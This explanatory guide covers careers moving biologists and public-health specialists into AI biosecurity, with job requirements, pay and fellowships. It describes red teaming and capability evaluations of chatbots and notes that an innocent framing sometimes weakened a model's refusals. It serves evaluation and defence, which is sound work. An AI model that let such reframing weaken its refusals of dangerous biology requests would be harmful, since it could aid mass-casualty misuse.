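# Moving from the life sciences and public health into AI biosecurity and AI safety work

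## What is AI biosecurity work, and why does it need biologists and public-health specialists?

AI biosecurity is work to stop AI systems from helping to cause biological harm, and to use AI to defend against it. It borrows from two older practices that people often confuse. Biosafety guards against accidents with biological agents, such as a laboratory leak. Biosecurity guards against their theft, misuse or deliberate release. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers the year to July 2026, also treats accidental and deliberate threats separately. AI biosecurity deals mainly with deliberate threats. AI companies usually group it with other mass-casualty weapon risks under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

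Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that people could also use legitimate research to cause harm. A vaccine developer and an attacker may both need to grow a virus, and an AI model that explains the technique well would help either. Most people who ask about viruses have good reasons, so a company cannot simply train its model to refuse their questions. The problem arises with general chatbots, which can explain and troubleshoot, and with biological AI models, which learn from data such as protein or genome sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best known of the biological models.

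Developers test for biological risk before release because the result decides which protections a model ships with. OpenAI's internal rules require extra safeguards for models rated "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026) applied that rating to two new models. Testing before release also matters because a company can patch a chatbot later but cannot take back advice the chatbot has already given. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall the model at all. In a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Help wanted* quoted in July, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ranked biological attacks as the most worrying form of misuse. He thought an attack was unlikely to follow as soon as one became widely possible, but saw a serious risk of a major one within a few years.

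### What people in the field do

The work usually starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps AI would make easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety report describes severe harm as a chain of successful steps, and OpenAI spread its barriers along that chain so that an attacker who gets past one still faces others. Biologists are useful here because they know which steps often fail even for trained people, and good advice on those steps would help an attacker most.

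A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, in this case on tasks relevant to biological risk. The evaluator writes questions or computer tasks, runs the model on them and compares its results with people's. Companies run these evaluations in-house and also invite outsiders to run them. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit evaluator, tested an OpenAI model before its limited release in June 2026. OpenAI's content filters were switched off so that the testers could see what the model could do without them.

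Red teaming is less scripted. The tester acts as a determined misuser would and looks for weaknesses to fix. Open-ended conversation is a related but less adversarial method. In April 2026, three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models mostly answered risky questions with generalities, though an innocent framing sometimes weakened a refusal. Software can count refusals, but it takes a specialist to judge whether what the model said after refusing would have been useful to someone.

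Safeguards are the filters, access rules and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help, and somebody has to decide what they should block. To help with this, SecureBio's experts wrote 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 percent of the safe ones. The best systems refuse over 90 percent of the high-risk prompts. Product policy staff turn such judgements into rules for ordinary users and looser rules for vetted researchers. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive biological capabilities for "trusted defenders", and Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers the company's latest systems for designing vaccines.

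Government advisers report the results to ministers and officials, who have to act on evidence they cannot check. Public-health specialists fit most naturally into defensive work. Google DeepMind is using AI to make metagenomic sequencing cheaper. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal an outbreak early. An epidemiologist knows what a health agency would do with such a warning and how many false alarms the agency could tolerate.

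### From a vague worry to a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is seeking a virologist to "translate ambiguous biological risk questions into rigorous empirical evaluations" (job posting for *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, deadline 6 September 2026). AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The case below is invented, but it follows the steps in that posting and borrows its methods from published tests.

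Suppose an official asks whether a new chatbot "makes virology easier for amateurs". That question is too vague to test. A virologist can narrow it to whether, when a routine laboratory procedure fails, the model gives correct advice as often as an experienced scientist would.

She then chooses harmless stand-in tasks that call on the same skills as the worrying work, such as keeping an ordinary cell line alive or explaining why a blank sample gave a signal. Success on a stand-in is weaker evidence than success on the real task, and she will have to say so in her report. She writes forty questions based on failures she has seen, none involving a dangerous pathogen. She has colleagues check them and drops any that a non-expert can answer with a web search.

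She writes the marking scheme before looking at any model answers, listing what each answer must and must not contain. One question describes freshly thawed cells whose liquid has turned cloudy after two days. A correct answer must include bacterial contamination as the likely cause and advice to throw the culture away. Eight virologists each answer ten questions in their own specialities to provide an expert baseline.

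The model's fluent reply to the cloudy-culture question names contamination, then suggests adding antibiotics and carrying on. The answer fails because antibiotics can hide an infection without clearing it, though the suggestion sounds sensible and students do the same. An engineer marking alone might well have passed it. The need to judge such answers is much of the case for hiring biologists, and the AISI posting describes this task as telling meaningful outputs from "merely plausible-sounding" ones.

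Suppose the model gets 24 of 40 right (60 percent) and the experts 28 of 80 (35 percent). If every answer counts as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 25-point gap runs from about 7 to 43 points. She reports that the model probably beats individual experts at this kind of advice, but that the size of its lead is uncertain. She adds that the model may have seen similar questions in training, which would inflate its score, and that better prompting might have raised the score. The test also doesn't measure whether an amateur could carry out the advice.

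### Two studies: knowledge and hands

SecureBio built a full-scale version of such a test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists supplied more than 500 troubleshooting problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions double-blind, and the team removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on subsets matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the same subsets.

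Newer models have gone further. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection used a revised version of the test without images, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the full test.

| Test-taker | Version | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | Full, 322 questions | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| o3 | Full | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Full | 52.0% | SecureBio |
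| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | Full | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Expert virologists | Revised, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam (November 2026) | Revised, text-only | 52% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| GLM-5.2, the best open model in that comparison | Revised, text-only | 56.4% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each outscored every expert who took the test. The experts' score of 22 percent is low partly because the scoring is strict. In the multiple-choice format, a test-taker must tick every true statement and no false one, so a blind guess succeeds about one time in sixteen with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten. The answer key also records what several virologists agreed on, so a low score shows how often a single specialist disagrees with the group. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models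 consistently disagreed with the key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once the experts who supply the standard are no longer a reliable one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners at the bench. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory in Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the web without AI. Nobody taught them the techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus of a type common in gene therapy. Together they approximated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Setting details such as the pass mark for cell culture took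 biological knowledge. To pass, participants had to complete three successive rounds of growth, with at least 85 percent of the cells alive in the last two. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors could not tell whose work they were judging.

Four people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the team estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI reduced success) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

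The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but so few people finished that the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also now about a year and a half old. The trial does establish that, in 2025, access to models that scored high on a virology quiz did not turn novices into competent virologists. Even after consulting experts and running a pilot, Hong and colleagues badly overestimated how many beginners would finish, which shows why evaluators need people who know laboratory work.

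### Who employs these people

The AI companies hire for all of the work above. Governments also test models. The UK does this through AISI, and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. SecureBio and Active Site, the group behind the laboratory trial, are independent evaluators. Think tanks such as RAND study the threat and advise on policy.

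Demand is growing, though the public figures are incomplete. Axios counted 32 misuse-prevention openings at Anthropic in July 2026, but these also covered explosives, nuclear material, scams and cybercrime. OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at the same time. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount during 2025.

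The AI Security Institute (AISI) had "around 20 people" on its chemical and biological team, according to its *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio* posting, which is undated but was online in May 2026. The virologist posting says the team will "hugely scale" its evaluations and research over twelve months, which refers to the amount of work rather than the number of staff. AISI's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* posting, online in September, mentions hiring "as the team grows", but none of these postings gives a target headcount.

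The UK is also setting up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab for defensive work. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced it on 24 October with backing of up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providing the rest as credits and access to models rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, a job posting from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) that was online in June, described plans for a non-profit that would work on disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and the evolution of pathogens. The deputy director was to recruit its leaders and a "first wave of scientists and engineers", but the posting didn't state how many.

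### Safety posts and life-science posts

A biology job at an AI company is not necessarily a safety job. Anthropic's job post *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences*, online in January 2026, describes a life-science team that aims to speed biology up, by a factor of ten if it can. Applicants can mistake this for safety work because the job also involves designing evaluations of what models can do in biology. The life-science team wants models to score higher on these evaluations, whereas a safety team measures similar abilities to decide what to restrict, and from whom.

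The word "biology" in a job title doesn't show how much computing the job involves. A biology-expert post mainly requires knowledge of biology, biosecurity or public health, while a machine-learning post mainly requires experience in building, adapting or testing AI models. The life-science research post requires long experience of both. Anthropic's *Research Associate, Biology*, listed on a job board in July 2026, is a biology-expert post in which the associate runs bench experiments and develops no AI models. The results may inform how Anthropic evaluates and improves its models, but the team's stated aim is to make fundamental biological discoveries, and the associate's duties don't include preventing misuse.

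## What do employers ask for, and do they waive machine-learning experience?

In 2026 most posts for biology experts did not require applicants to have built or trained an AI model, but many did require experience of testing chatbots, a grasp of how models learn, or good Python. Employers that asked for none of these usually wanted a doctorate or years of work in biosecurity or a related field.

### How far the waiver goes

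Two research vacancies at the AI Security Institute (AISI), both with a deadline of 6 September 2026, allow the clearest comparison because they were in the same chemical and biological team and had the same pay. The virologist role asked for a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience with pathogens, as well as experience of applying biosecurity principles to emerging technologies, ideally AI. Applicants did not need to be machine-learning researchers, but they had to know frontier AI (the most capable current models) well enough to discuss test design with engineers. Coding was optional.

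For its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* role, the AI Security Institute required hands-on experience with biological AI models, the ability to write maintainable Python code, and experience with PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) or a similar tool. Applicants needed to know enough biology to judge the data, but deep knowledge of a speciality such as virology was optional.

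OpenAI waived the most machine-learning experience. For its *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, it asked for no machine learning or coding, but wanted seven years' experience, or equivalent depth, in fields that included biosecurity, public health and laboratory research. For its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, it asked for at least eight years of technical CBRN work and treated experience of testing AI models as a bonus. For its *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation*, Google DeepMind made experience with language models, the technology behind chatbots, optional, but required 15 years with dangerous pathogens in a security, defence or biosecurity setting. A new PhD graduate would probably not qualify for any of the three, so these waivers mainly help people in mid-career or later.

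Think tanks ask for fewer years. RAND's *AI & Biosecurity Research Resident*, advertised in May 2026, required no machine learning. For the lowest of its three levels, applicants needed a PhD, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's with five. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience set no degree or number of years for its *Biosecurity Policy Manager*, though it wanted experience in biosecurity or a related field. The role had two specialisms. The Centre preferred someone with a mixed background in machine learning and biology for AI biosecurity, and immunologists, diagnostics specialists and the like for vaccines and early warning. A biologist with no machine learning could therefore have joined the team but been a poor match for its AI work.

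Some employers want experience of testing AI rather than building it. Google DeepMind's July 2026 job posting for a *Senior Virologist* required two years of biosecurity work on AI, including risk assessments of language models. The company may have asked for less before. A job board's summary of its 2025 posting, *Virologist, 24 Month Fixed Term Contract, UK*, lists a PhD and knowledge of pathogens and biosecurity but no AI experience, although the summary may be incomplete.

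CAISI, a US government agency, set a similar condition in *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, an advert for a biologist to test chatbots. It accepted a biology degree or equivalent coursework and experience, but also required a year of applying biology, epidemiology or a related field to security evaluations of AI systems. Few organisations run such evaluations, though CAISI counted unpaid work towards the year.

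Anthropic's requirements are harder to summarize because its wording has changed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* called for a biology degree or research experience, clean Python and familiarity with prompting language models. In a posting dated 15 July 2026 for a Biological Safety Research Scientist, Anthropic (2026) required extensive scientific computing and data analysis but only preferred a background in AI. In *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological Safety* (2026), which a job board listed six days later, Anthropic told applicants they "do not need to be an ML researcher today", but the minimum qualifications included an excellent grasp of machine-learning fundamentals. The person hired would help train classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests.

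Both July dates come from job boards, so the order of the two versions is uncertain. But Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, advertised in early September, also requires machine-learning fundamentals, which suggests that the stricter wording is newer. On paper, knowing biology alone would not be enough to get the job, but a biologist could learn the fundamentals without becoming a machine-learning researcher.

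Other jobs with biology in the title are machine-learning jobs. A job board listed NIST's *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models* in February 2026. CAISI required a year of specialised experience in research on biological AI models and accepted no degree as a substitute. For the higher of two grades, its example of suitable experience was having written a widely used model or benchmark. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, which had closed by August, was aimed at research engineers. OpenAI accepted experience in "another technical domain applicable to AI risk", which might cover some biologists, but listed no biological qualification.

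RAND has both types of post. In late 2025, it advertised for a resident to study AI-enabled biological tools and listed knowledge of PyTorch or similar software and experience training models. It accepted degrees in biology or computing for its *AI Security / Biosecurity Engineer* post (2026) and made a biosecurity background optional.

### The postings compared

"Optional" below covers anything that the employer called preferred, a plus or nice to have.

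| Date | Employer and post | Degree | Years | Machine learning or AI | Coding | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology-expert posts** | | | | | | |
| Deadline 6 Sept 2026 | AI Security Institute, virologist | PhD or equivalent | None set | Fluency in frontier AI; no research background needed | Optional | £65,000–£145,000 |
| 15 July 2026 | Anthropic, Biological Safety Research Scientist | PhD or equivalent | None set | Optional | Required, Python preferred | $300,000–$405,000 |
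| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic, Research Scientist/Engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent | 8 in life sciences, optional | Fundamentals required | Strong Python | $300,000–$405,000 |
| Early Sept 2026 | Anthropic, Research Manager | Bachelor's or equivalent | 8 in life sciences, optional | Fundamentals required | Python | $405,000–$485,000 |
| 2 July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Senior Virologist | PhD or equivalent | 2 postdoctoral or clinical | 2 years of biosecurity work on AI | Optional | $174,000–$253,000 |
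| 29 July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Principal Virologist | PhD or equivalent | 15 | Optional | Optional | $307,000–$427,000 |
| 2026, undated | OpenAI, Red Teaming Specialist | Scientific background | 8 | Optional | Not named | $158,400–$320,000 |
| 2026, undated | OpenAI, Biosecurity Policy Manager | None named | 7 or equivalent depth | None | None | $261,000–$290,000 |
| 2026, undated | CAISI, biologist | Biology or related, or equivalent | 1, in AI evaluation | Evaluation experience required | Not named | Not shown |
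| May 2026 | RAND, Research Resident | PhD, master's or bachelor's | 0, 3 or 5, by degree | None | None, but quantitative modelling | $126,400–$274,300 |
| Deadline 18 Jan 2026 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Policy Manager | None named | None set | Wanted for the AI specialism only | None | £70,000–£90,000 |
| **Machine-learning posts** | | | | | | |
| Deadline 6 Sept 2026 | AI Security Institute, Biological Models | None named | None set | Hands-on work with biological AI models | Python, PyTorch or similar | £65,000–£145,000 |
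| Feb 2026 | CAISI, biological AI models | Does not count | 1 | Research on biological AI models | IT experience | Not shown |
| Closed by Aug 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks | None named | None set | Research engineering or similar | Implied by the role | Not shown |

Some of these requirements are stricter than others. Anthropic and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both encourage people who miss some of the criteria to apply, and OpenAI only describes who "might thrive". CAISI's minimums are legal thresholds. Its human-resources office checks them before a scientist considers the application, and reads only the first two pages of a résumé. An academic who sends a ten-page list of publications could lose credit for the experience that qualifies her.

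### What employers want from a biologist

Employers ask most often for experimental judgement. The AI Security Institute wants its virologist to notice confounders and poorly chosen stand-in tasks. Anthropic wants people who can draw defensible conclusions from noisy results. Someone who has spent years in a lab has practised this by working out whether experiments failed because of a wrong idea or a bad reagent.

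Laboratory experience matters most where the employer expects the biologist to judge how difficult something would be in practice. Google DeepMind required candidates for principal virologist to have worked at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four containment levels, or at a high-containment version of level 2. AISI listed wet-lab virology as optional but required deep work on pathogens or related microbiology. In its July postings, Anthropic emphasises modern techniques for measuring biological systems and for altering them, such as genome editing and gene synthesis, so a field biologist or a traditional microbiologist might have trouble qualifying.

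Some jobs combine lab work with the study of AI. Around September 2026, SecureBio was recruiting a scientist to use AI to improve its sequencing protocols and to record how much the AI contributed, according to the listing *Senior Scientist, AI-Assisted Lab Optimization* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

Employers also expect dual-use knowledge, which a biology degree may barely cover. Anthropic names the Biological Weapons Convention (the treaty banning such weapons), the US rules on possessing listed pathogens and toxins, and the guidelines of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls. An applicant can learn the basics of these from public documents. AISI asks for the ability to tell a theoretical risk from a practical one. This takes longer to acquire and depends partly on tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that published methods leave out.

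Writing for decision-makers appears in almost every post, and some employers test it. RAND required a writing sample of at least three pages and accepted coursework. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sets its virology candidates a take-home exercise, then questions them about it in a technical interview. It describes the skill as communicating uncertainty "without blurring the bottom line". Some posts also require discretion, which is harder to test. OpenAI's red-teaming specialist handles material that could help an attacker, and AISI's staff may work with classified information, so a scientist used to publishing everything would have to accept keeping some results private.

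Among the biology-expert posts above, only Anthropic's require coding. Google DeepMind and AISI prefer virologists who are comfortable with code or command-line tools, so that they can work with engineers. A biologist who has analysed her own sequencing data may already code well enough for those two employers, but Anthropic wants people who build and maintain their own tools.

### Where public-health experience counts

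Epidemiologists estimate risks from incomplete data and explain them to officials who must act before the data improve. RAND values these skills and accepts degrees in public health and epidemiology. It asks for quantitative modelling, including the modelling of uncertainty. Applicants with a public-health doctorate must also show proficiency in formal methods of decision analysis, a condition that RAND does not apply to biologists.

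The policy post at OpenAI is the best match at an AI company, because OpenAI wants someone who understands how clinicians and public-health practitioners use AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also works on early warning, protective equipment and reducing transmission inside buildings, all familiar to a public-health specialist.

Other openings are narrower. OpenAI counts "public health security" as relevant expertise for red teaming, but it also asks for eight years of technical CBRN work, which favours someone who has planned for biological incidents over someone who has studied diet or smoking. CAISI also lists epidemiology, but only for applicants who have already used it to evaluate AI. AISI accepts a PhD in infectious disease and values experience at public-health bodies, so a clinical microbiologist could be a strong candidate for its virology post. Anthropic's research posts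 emphasise engineering organisms, so they suit few epidemiologists, even those who code well.

### Pay

AI companies pay far more than the UK government. AISI's usual range ends at £145,000, well below the $300,000 where Anthropic's research range starts. AISI's figures include both a base salary and a technical allowance. At the lowest level advertised for its virologist post, the base was £39,850 and the allowance was between £25,150 and £35,150. AISI's generous pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base. Axios put pay for Anthropic's misuse-prevention analysts in the mid- to upper-$200,000s and observed that talent was going to companies instead of government.

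Machine-learning skill does not always raise the salary. AISI used the same scale for both its research posts. RAND's machine-learning-heavy resident post paid $141,800 to $267,100, close to the $145,600 to $274,300 it later offered biosecurity residents at the same two levels. OpenAI appears to pay more for machine-learning skill. Axios reported a salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for its researcher in biological and chemical risks, probably the engineering post described above, while the red-teaming specialist post paid at most $320,000. OpenAI adds equity to the biology-expert salaries, and Google DeepMind adds equity and target bonuses of 15 percent for the senior virologist and 30 percent for the principal.

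### Clearance, nationality and location

A qualified scientist can still be ineligible for a chemical or biological post at the AI Security Institute (AISI), because staff must pass two levels of UK vetting, Security Check (SC) and the more intrusive Developed Vetting (DV). AISI sponsors the process, so applicants need no prior clearance, but they must meet residence requirements. For the virologist post, AISI expected five years in the UK for SC and around ten for DV. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an open call to scientists and engineers at all levels of seniority, sets a looser requirement for DV of five of the last ten years, including twelve months in a row. Its base salaries are slightly higher than those for the virologist post, which suggests that it is the later document. A virologist who moved to Britain six years ago would meet the looser requirement but not the stricter one,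 so she should ask AISI before ruling herself out.

The AI Security Institute may consider any nationality for the team's research posts, but it could consider only UK nationals, including dual nationals, for the team's £125,000 engineering lead post.

The biologist post at CAISI has the strictest requirement in the United States. Applicants must already hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret intelligence. People cannot apply for one on their own; an employer or agency has to sponsor them, so the requirement rules out most university biologists. A job board tagged NIST's biological-models post as open to US citizens only. OpenAI, citing export-control law, limited its research post to citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, which excludes foreign postdocs on temporary visas. RAND prefers applicants who could obtain a clearance but does not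 require this. Anthropic sponsors visas, though it cannot do so for every role or candidate, and promises to make every reasonable effort once it has made an offer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience may also sponsor visas.

Some employers also restrict where people can work. AISI expects its researchers in the London office at least three days a week. OpenAI's policy manager works in San Francisco, while its red-teaming specialist can work remotely within the United States. RAND also considers fully remote work. Google DeepMind offered its principal virologist a choice of six American cities. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind* gave 28 August as the deadline.

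### Who gets the jobs

Employers describe the candidate they hope for in a job posting, but the posting doesn't show how many people applied or whether the person hired met the description. The actual requirements may be looser or stricter than the posted ones. An employer short of virologists may overlook a missing year of AI work, while one with hundreds of applicants may choose a virologist who also codes, even though it listed coding as optional.

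Staff profiles give some indication of who employers hire. RAND's profile of *Jeffrey Lee* describes a molecular biologist with a background in global health, synthetic biology and science policy who now designs evaluations of AI systems. Before that, he had studied the international governance of AI and biology and held a technology-policy fellowship at RAND, so he brought policy experience as well as training in biology.

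## Which routes lead in, and what do career advisers recommend?

Career advisers mostly tell biologists to build on their speciality instead of retraining, and to try a course or a short project before committing to the field. Several programmes now offer such projects. But the four research fellowships described below all took their first dedicated biosecurity cohorts in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of where their fellows end up.

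### What 80,000 Hours advises

*Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* is a career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find work with a large social benefit. The scientific skills it lists include wet-lab work, computational biology, microbial ecology, virology, public health and medicine. It describes a doctorate as optional and gives the example of the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan that influenced the Biden administration and drew on research by two people who did not have PhDs at the time. However, it counts a realistic chance of getting into one of the world's top 30 or so PhD programmes as a useful sign of ability.

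The review suggests four ways to test fit:

- asking people in the field what they do all day
- taking a course
- working through a reading list
- joining a fellowship

It makes sense to start with a conversation because it takes an hour, whereas a fellowship takes months. 80,000 Hours says its advisees have succeeded with all four, but it doesn't say how many tried them and gave up.

80,000 Hours recommends that people later in their careers look for the best use of their existing strengths. That may mean a new research area, a new job or some extra skills, but "seldom complete retraining from scratch". The organisation still advises them to explore a little. For example, someone with a new biotechnology PhD might seek some exposure to policy. The advice suits a job market in which few posts for biology experts require machine-learning research.

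However, the review covers all of pandemic prevention, including protective equipment and disinfecting ultraviolet light, and much of that work doesn't involve AI. A biologist who follows its advice could be well prepared to work on vaccine stockpiling but not to test chatbots.

### The on-ramps model

In a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a molecular biology graduate described a common problem: the degree seemed relevant and the field sounded exciting, but the graduate could see no way to get from hearing about biosecurity to working in it full-time. The post, last updated in November 2024, proposes an "on-ramp" with four stages: hearing about the field (up to 10 hours), learning about it (10 to 40 hours), doing a project (40 to 100 hours over two or three months) and moving into full-time work.

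The author's main claim is that short, concrete projects fill the gap. This is plausible, because a finished project gives an employer something to judge and introduces the newcomer to people who can vouch for her. But the claim rests on the author's own experience, including work with the Oxford Biosecurity Group, which runs such projects. The group's *Last week to apply* (2025) asked project leaders for only two years' relevant experience after a first degree, or a completed biosecurity fellowship or project. The group paid them £1,500 for about eight weeks of part-time remote work.

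The hours indicate how much exposure someone might have at each stage, not whether they are qualified. A hundred hours will not replace the years of pathogen work that some employers want. The author also accepts that people skip stages and that working in a neighbouring field first can put them in a stronger position.

### Introductory courses

The course that 80,000 Hours recommends most prominently is *Biosecurity*, run by the British training organisation BlueDot Impact. It takes 30 hours, spread over either six days or six weeks. Participants spend two or three hours reading and writing for each session, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by a biosecurity specialist. The course assumes no knowledge of biology, so a virologist will already know parts of it and would gain more from the material on policy and defences, and from meeting the other participants.

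BlueDot Impact names Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and the AI Security Institute among the employers of its alumni. This is weak evidence that the course leads to jobs, because BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across three subjects and some may have already worked there.

A hackathon is a quicker test. BlueDot Impact, Apart Research and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub ran one in 2026 that required no biosecurity experience. BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon* offered some winners a fast track into a research fellowship.

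### Research fellowships

In a research fellowship, a participant works on one project with a mentor and usually finishes with a paper, policy brief, test or piece of software. The AIxBio Research Fellowship in Cambridge most closely matches AI biosecurity. ERA, which runs AI safety fellowships there, launched it with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and looked for people from biology, public health, policy and machine learning. The first round lasted eight weeks and ended in March 2026. The second, advertised in EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), began in July and lasted ten weeks.

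Braithwaite (2026), who co-founded the Hub, reports that around half of the first cohort were in biosecurity jobs within a few months. That is encouraging, but she doesn't give the cohort's size or say how many already had such jobs. It is also unclear when the fellowship will run again. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a winter 2027 programme with technical, governance and technical-governance streams, none devoted to biosecurity.

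MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, opened its biosecurity track with the cohort that ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026 (MATS, 2026). MATS welcomes biologists and epidemiologists to the track, but mentors' requirements differ. According to MATS's autumn listing, Fourth Eon, which develops screening for DNA orders, required Python and a good grasp of how biological molecules work. Another mentor wanted fellows with engineering skills for evaluations, but only a sceptical, analytical mind for threat modelling.

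One of the more promising projects for a bench scientist comes from Active Site, the group that ran the laboratory trial with novices. It expects to give MATS fellows the data from a new 2026 study, including chat logs and weekly laboratory notebooks. An experienced bench scientist could use those records to work out whether a beginner failed because of the chatbot's bad advice or their own poor technique.

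MATS reports that 75 percent of the people who finished its program before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. The biosecurity track didn't exist then, so the figure covers only people from other tracks. More than 80 percent of fellows who apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months get one.

SPAR suits people who cannot leave a job or degree. Participants work remotely and part-time on a mentor's project for three months, then present the result at a closing event for AI safety organisations, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. SPAR added biosecurity in spring 2026 and listed 11 projects in the subject. Applicants do not need research experience, but competition can be severe. The most popular project of autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests choosing less popular projects that call for skills the applicant already has.

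The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in London focuses on defences for when prevention fails, such as detection, protective equipment and treatments. Pivotal (2026) planned for at least 20 fellows in the first round and sought organisers as well as researchers. It advised applicants to look for a mentor whose interests match theirs, which in its experience often matters more than background. The round ended in October, so there is little evidence yet from its alumni's careers.

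### Policy placements and professional networks

The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Fellows train part-time and remotely for three months, then choose among host organisations and do whatever policy work the host needs. Applicants don't need policy experience, but the strongest can show knowledge of their technology through research, writing or work. More than 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University's notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). This is the best outcome figure any of these programmes publishes, though it covers fellows in every emerging technology, and they were strong candidates to begin with.

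Scientists with doctorates can also apply for the science and technology policy fellowships (STPF) of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), described in the US State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology*. Of the 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). AAAS added a group of AI fellows in Congress for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists NIST among the 2026–27 agencies, but a fellow there could be placed in any of its offices, not only CAISI. AAAS also has a newer fellowship for placements outside government, which has a minimum salary of $85,000 according to the University of Chicago's *American Association for the Advancement of Science AAAS Pathways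 to Policy Fellowship*.

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship is for people who already have some standing in the field. 80,000 Hours warns that it requires a deeper biosecurity background than the other fellowships they recommend. Fellows attend three multi-day workshops during the year and meet senior people in health security. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the programme accepted 25 of more than 270 applicants for 2026, or about 9 percent. The Center's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* gives the application rules.

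Brown University offers a one-year fellowship for early- and mid-career professionals. Fellows receive $30,000 and carry out a biosecurity or pandemic-preparedness project with a partner institution, according to the Brown Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement*. The current round runs until August 2027.

The table gives the terms of the latest round and how things stood in early December 2026.

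| Programme | Length | Pay | Who can enter | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot biosecurity course | 30 hours | None; free to take | Any background | Taking applications in November | BlueDot Impact |
| AIxBio Research Fellowship | 10 weeks | £34,125 a year pro rata (about £6,600), plus housing | Anyone 18 or over | Summer round over | EBRC |
| MATS biosecurity track | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing | Varies by mentor | Winter applications closed 6 September; starts 19 January | MATS |
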